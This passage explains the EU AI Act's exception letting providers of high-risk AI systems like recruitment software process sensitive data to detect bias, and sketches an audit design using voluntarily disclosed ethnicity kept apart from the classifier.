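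The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, made an exception that let providers of high-risk systems, which include recruitment software, process sensitive data to detect and correct bias. They could do so only when it was strictly necessary and other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be adequate. Providers had to restrict access to the sensitive data, not share them with other parties, and delete them once they had corrected the bias. The European Commission proposed extending the exception to other AI systems in November 2025, and the EU amended the act in 2026, so an organisation should check the amended text before relying on these conditions.

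These exceptions allow an organisation to withhold protected attributes from the classifier and still use them to audit its decisions. The organisation could ask a sample of applicants to state their ethnic origin voluntarily, store the answers where recruiters and the classifier can't access them, and let only the auditor link them to the decisions. People who answer may differ from those who refuse, so the audit could still miss a problem.
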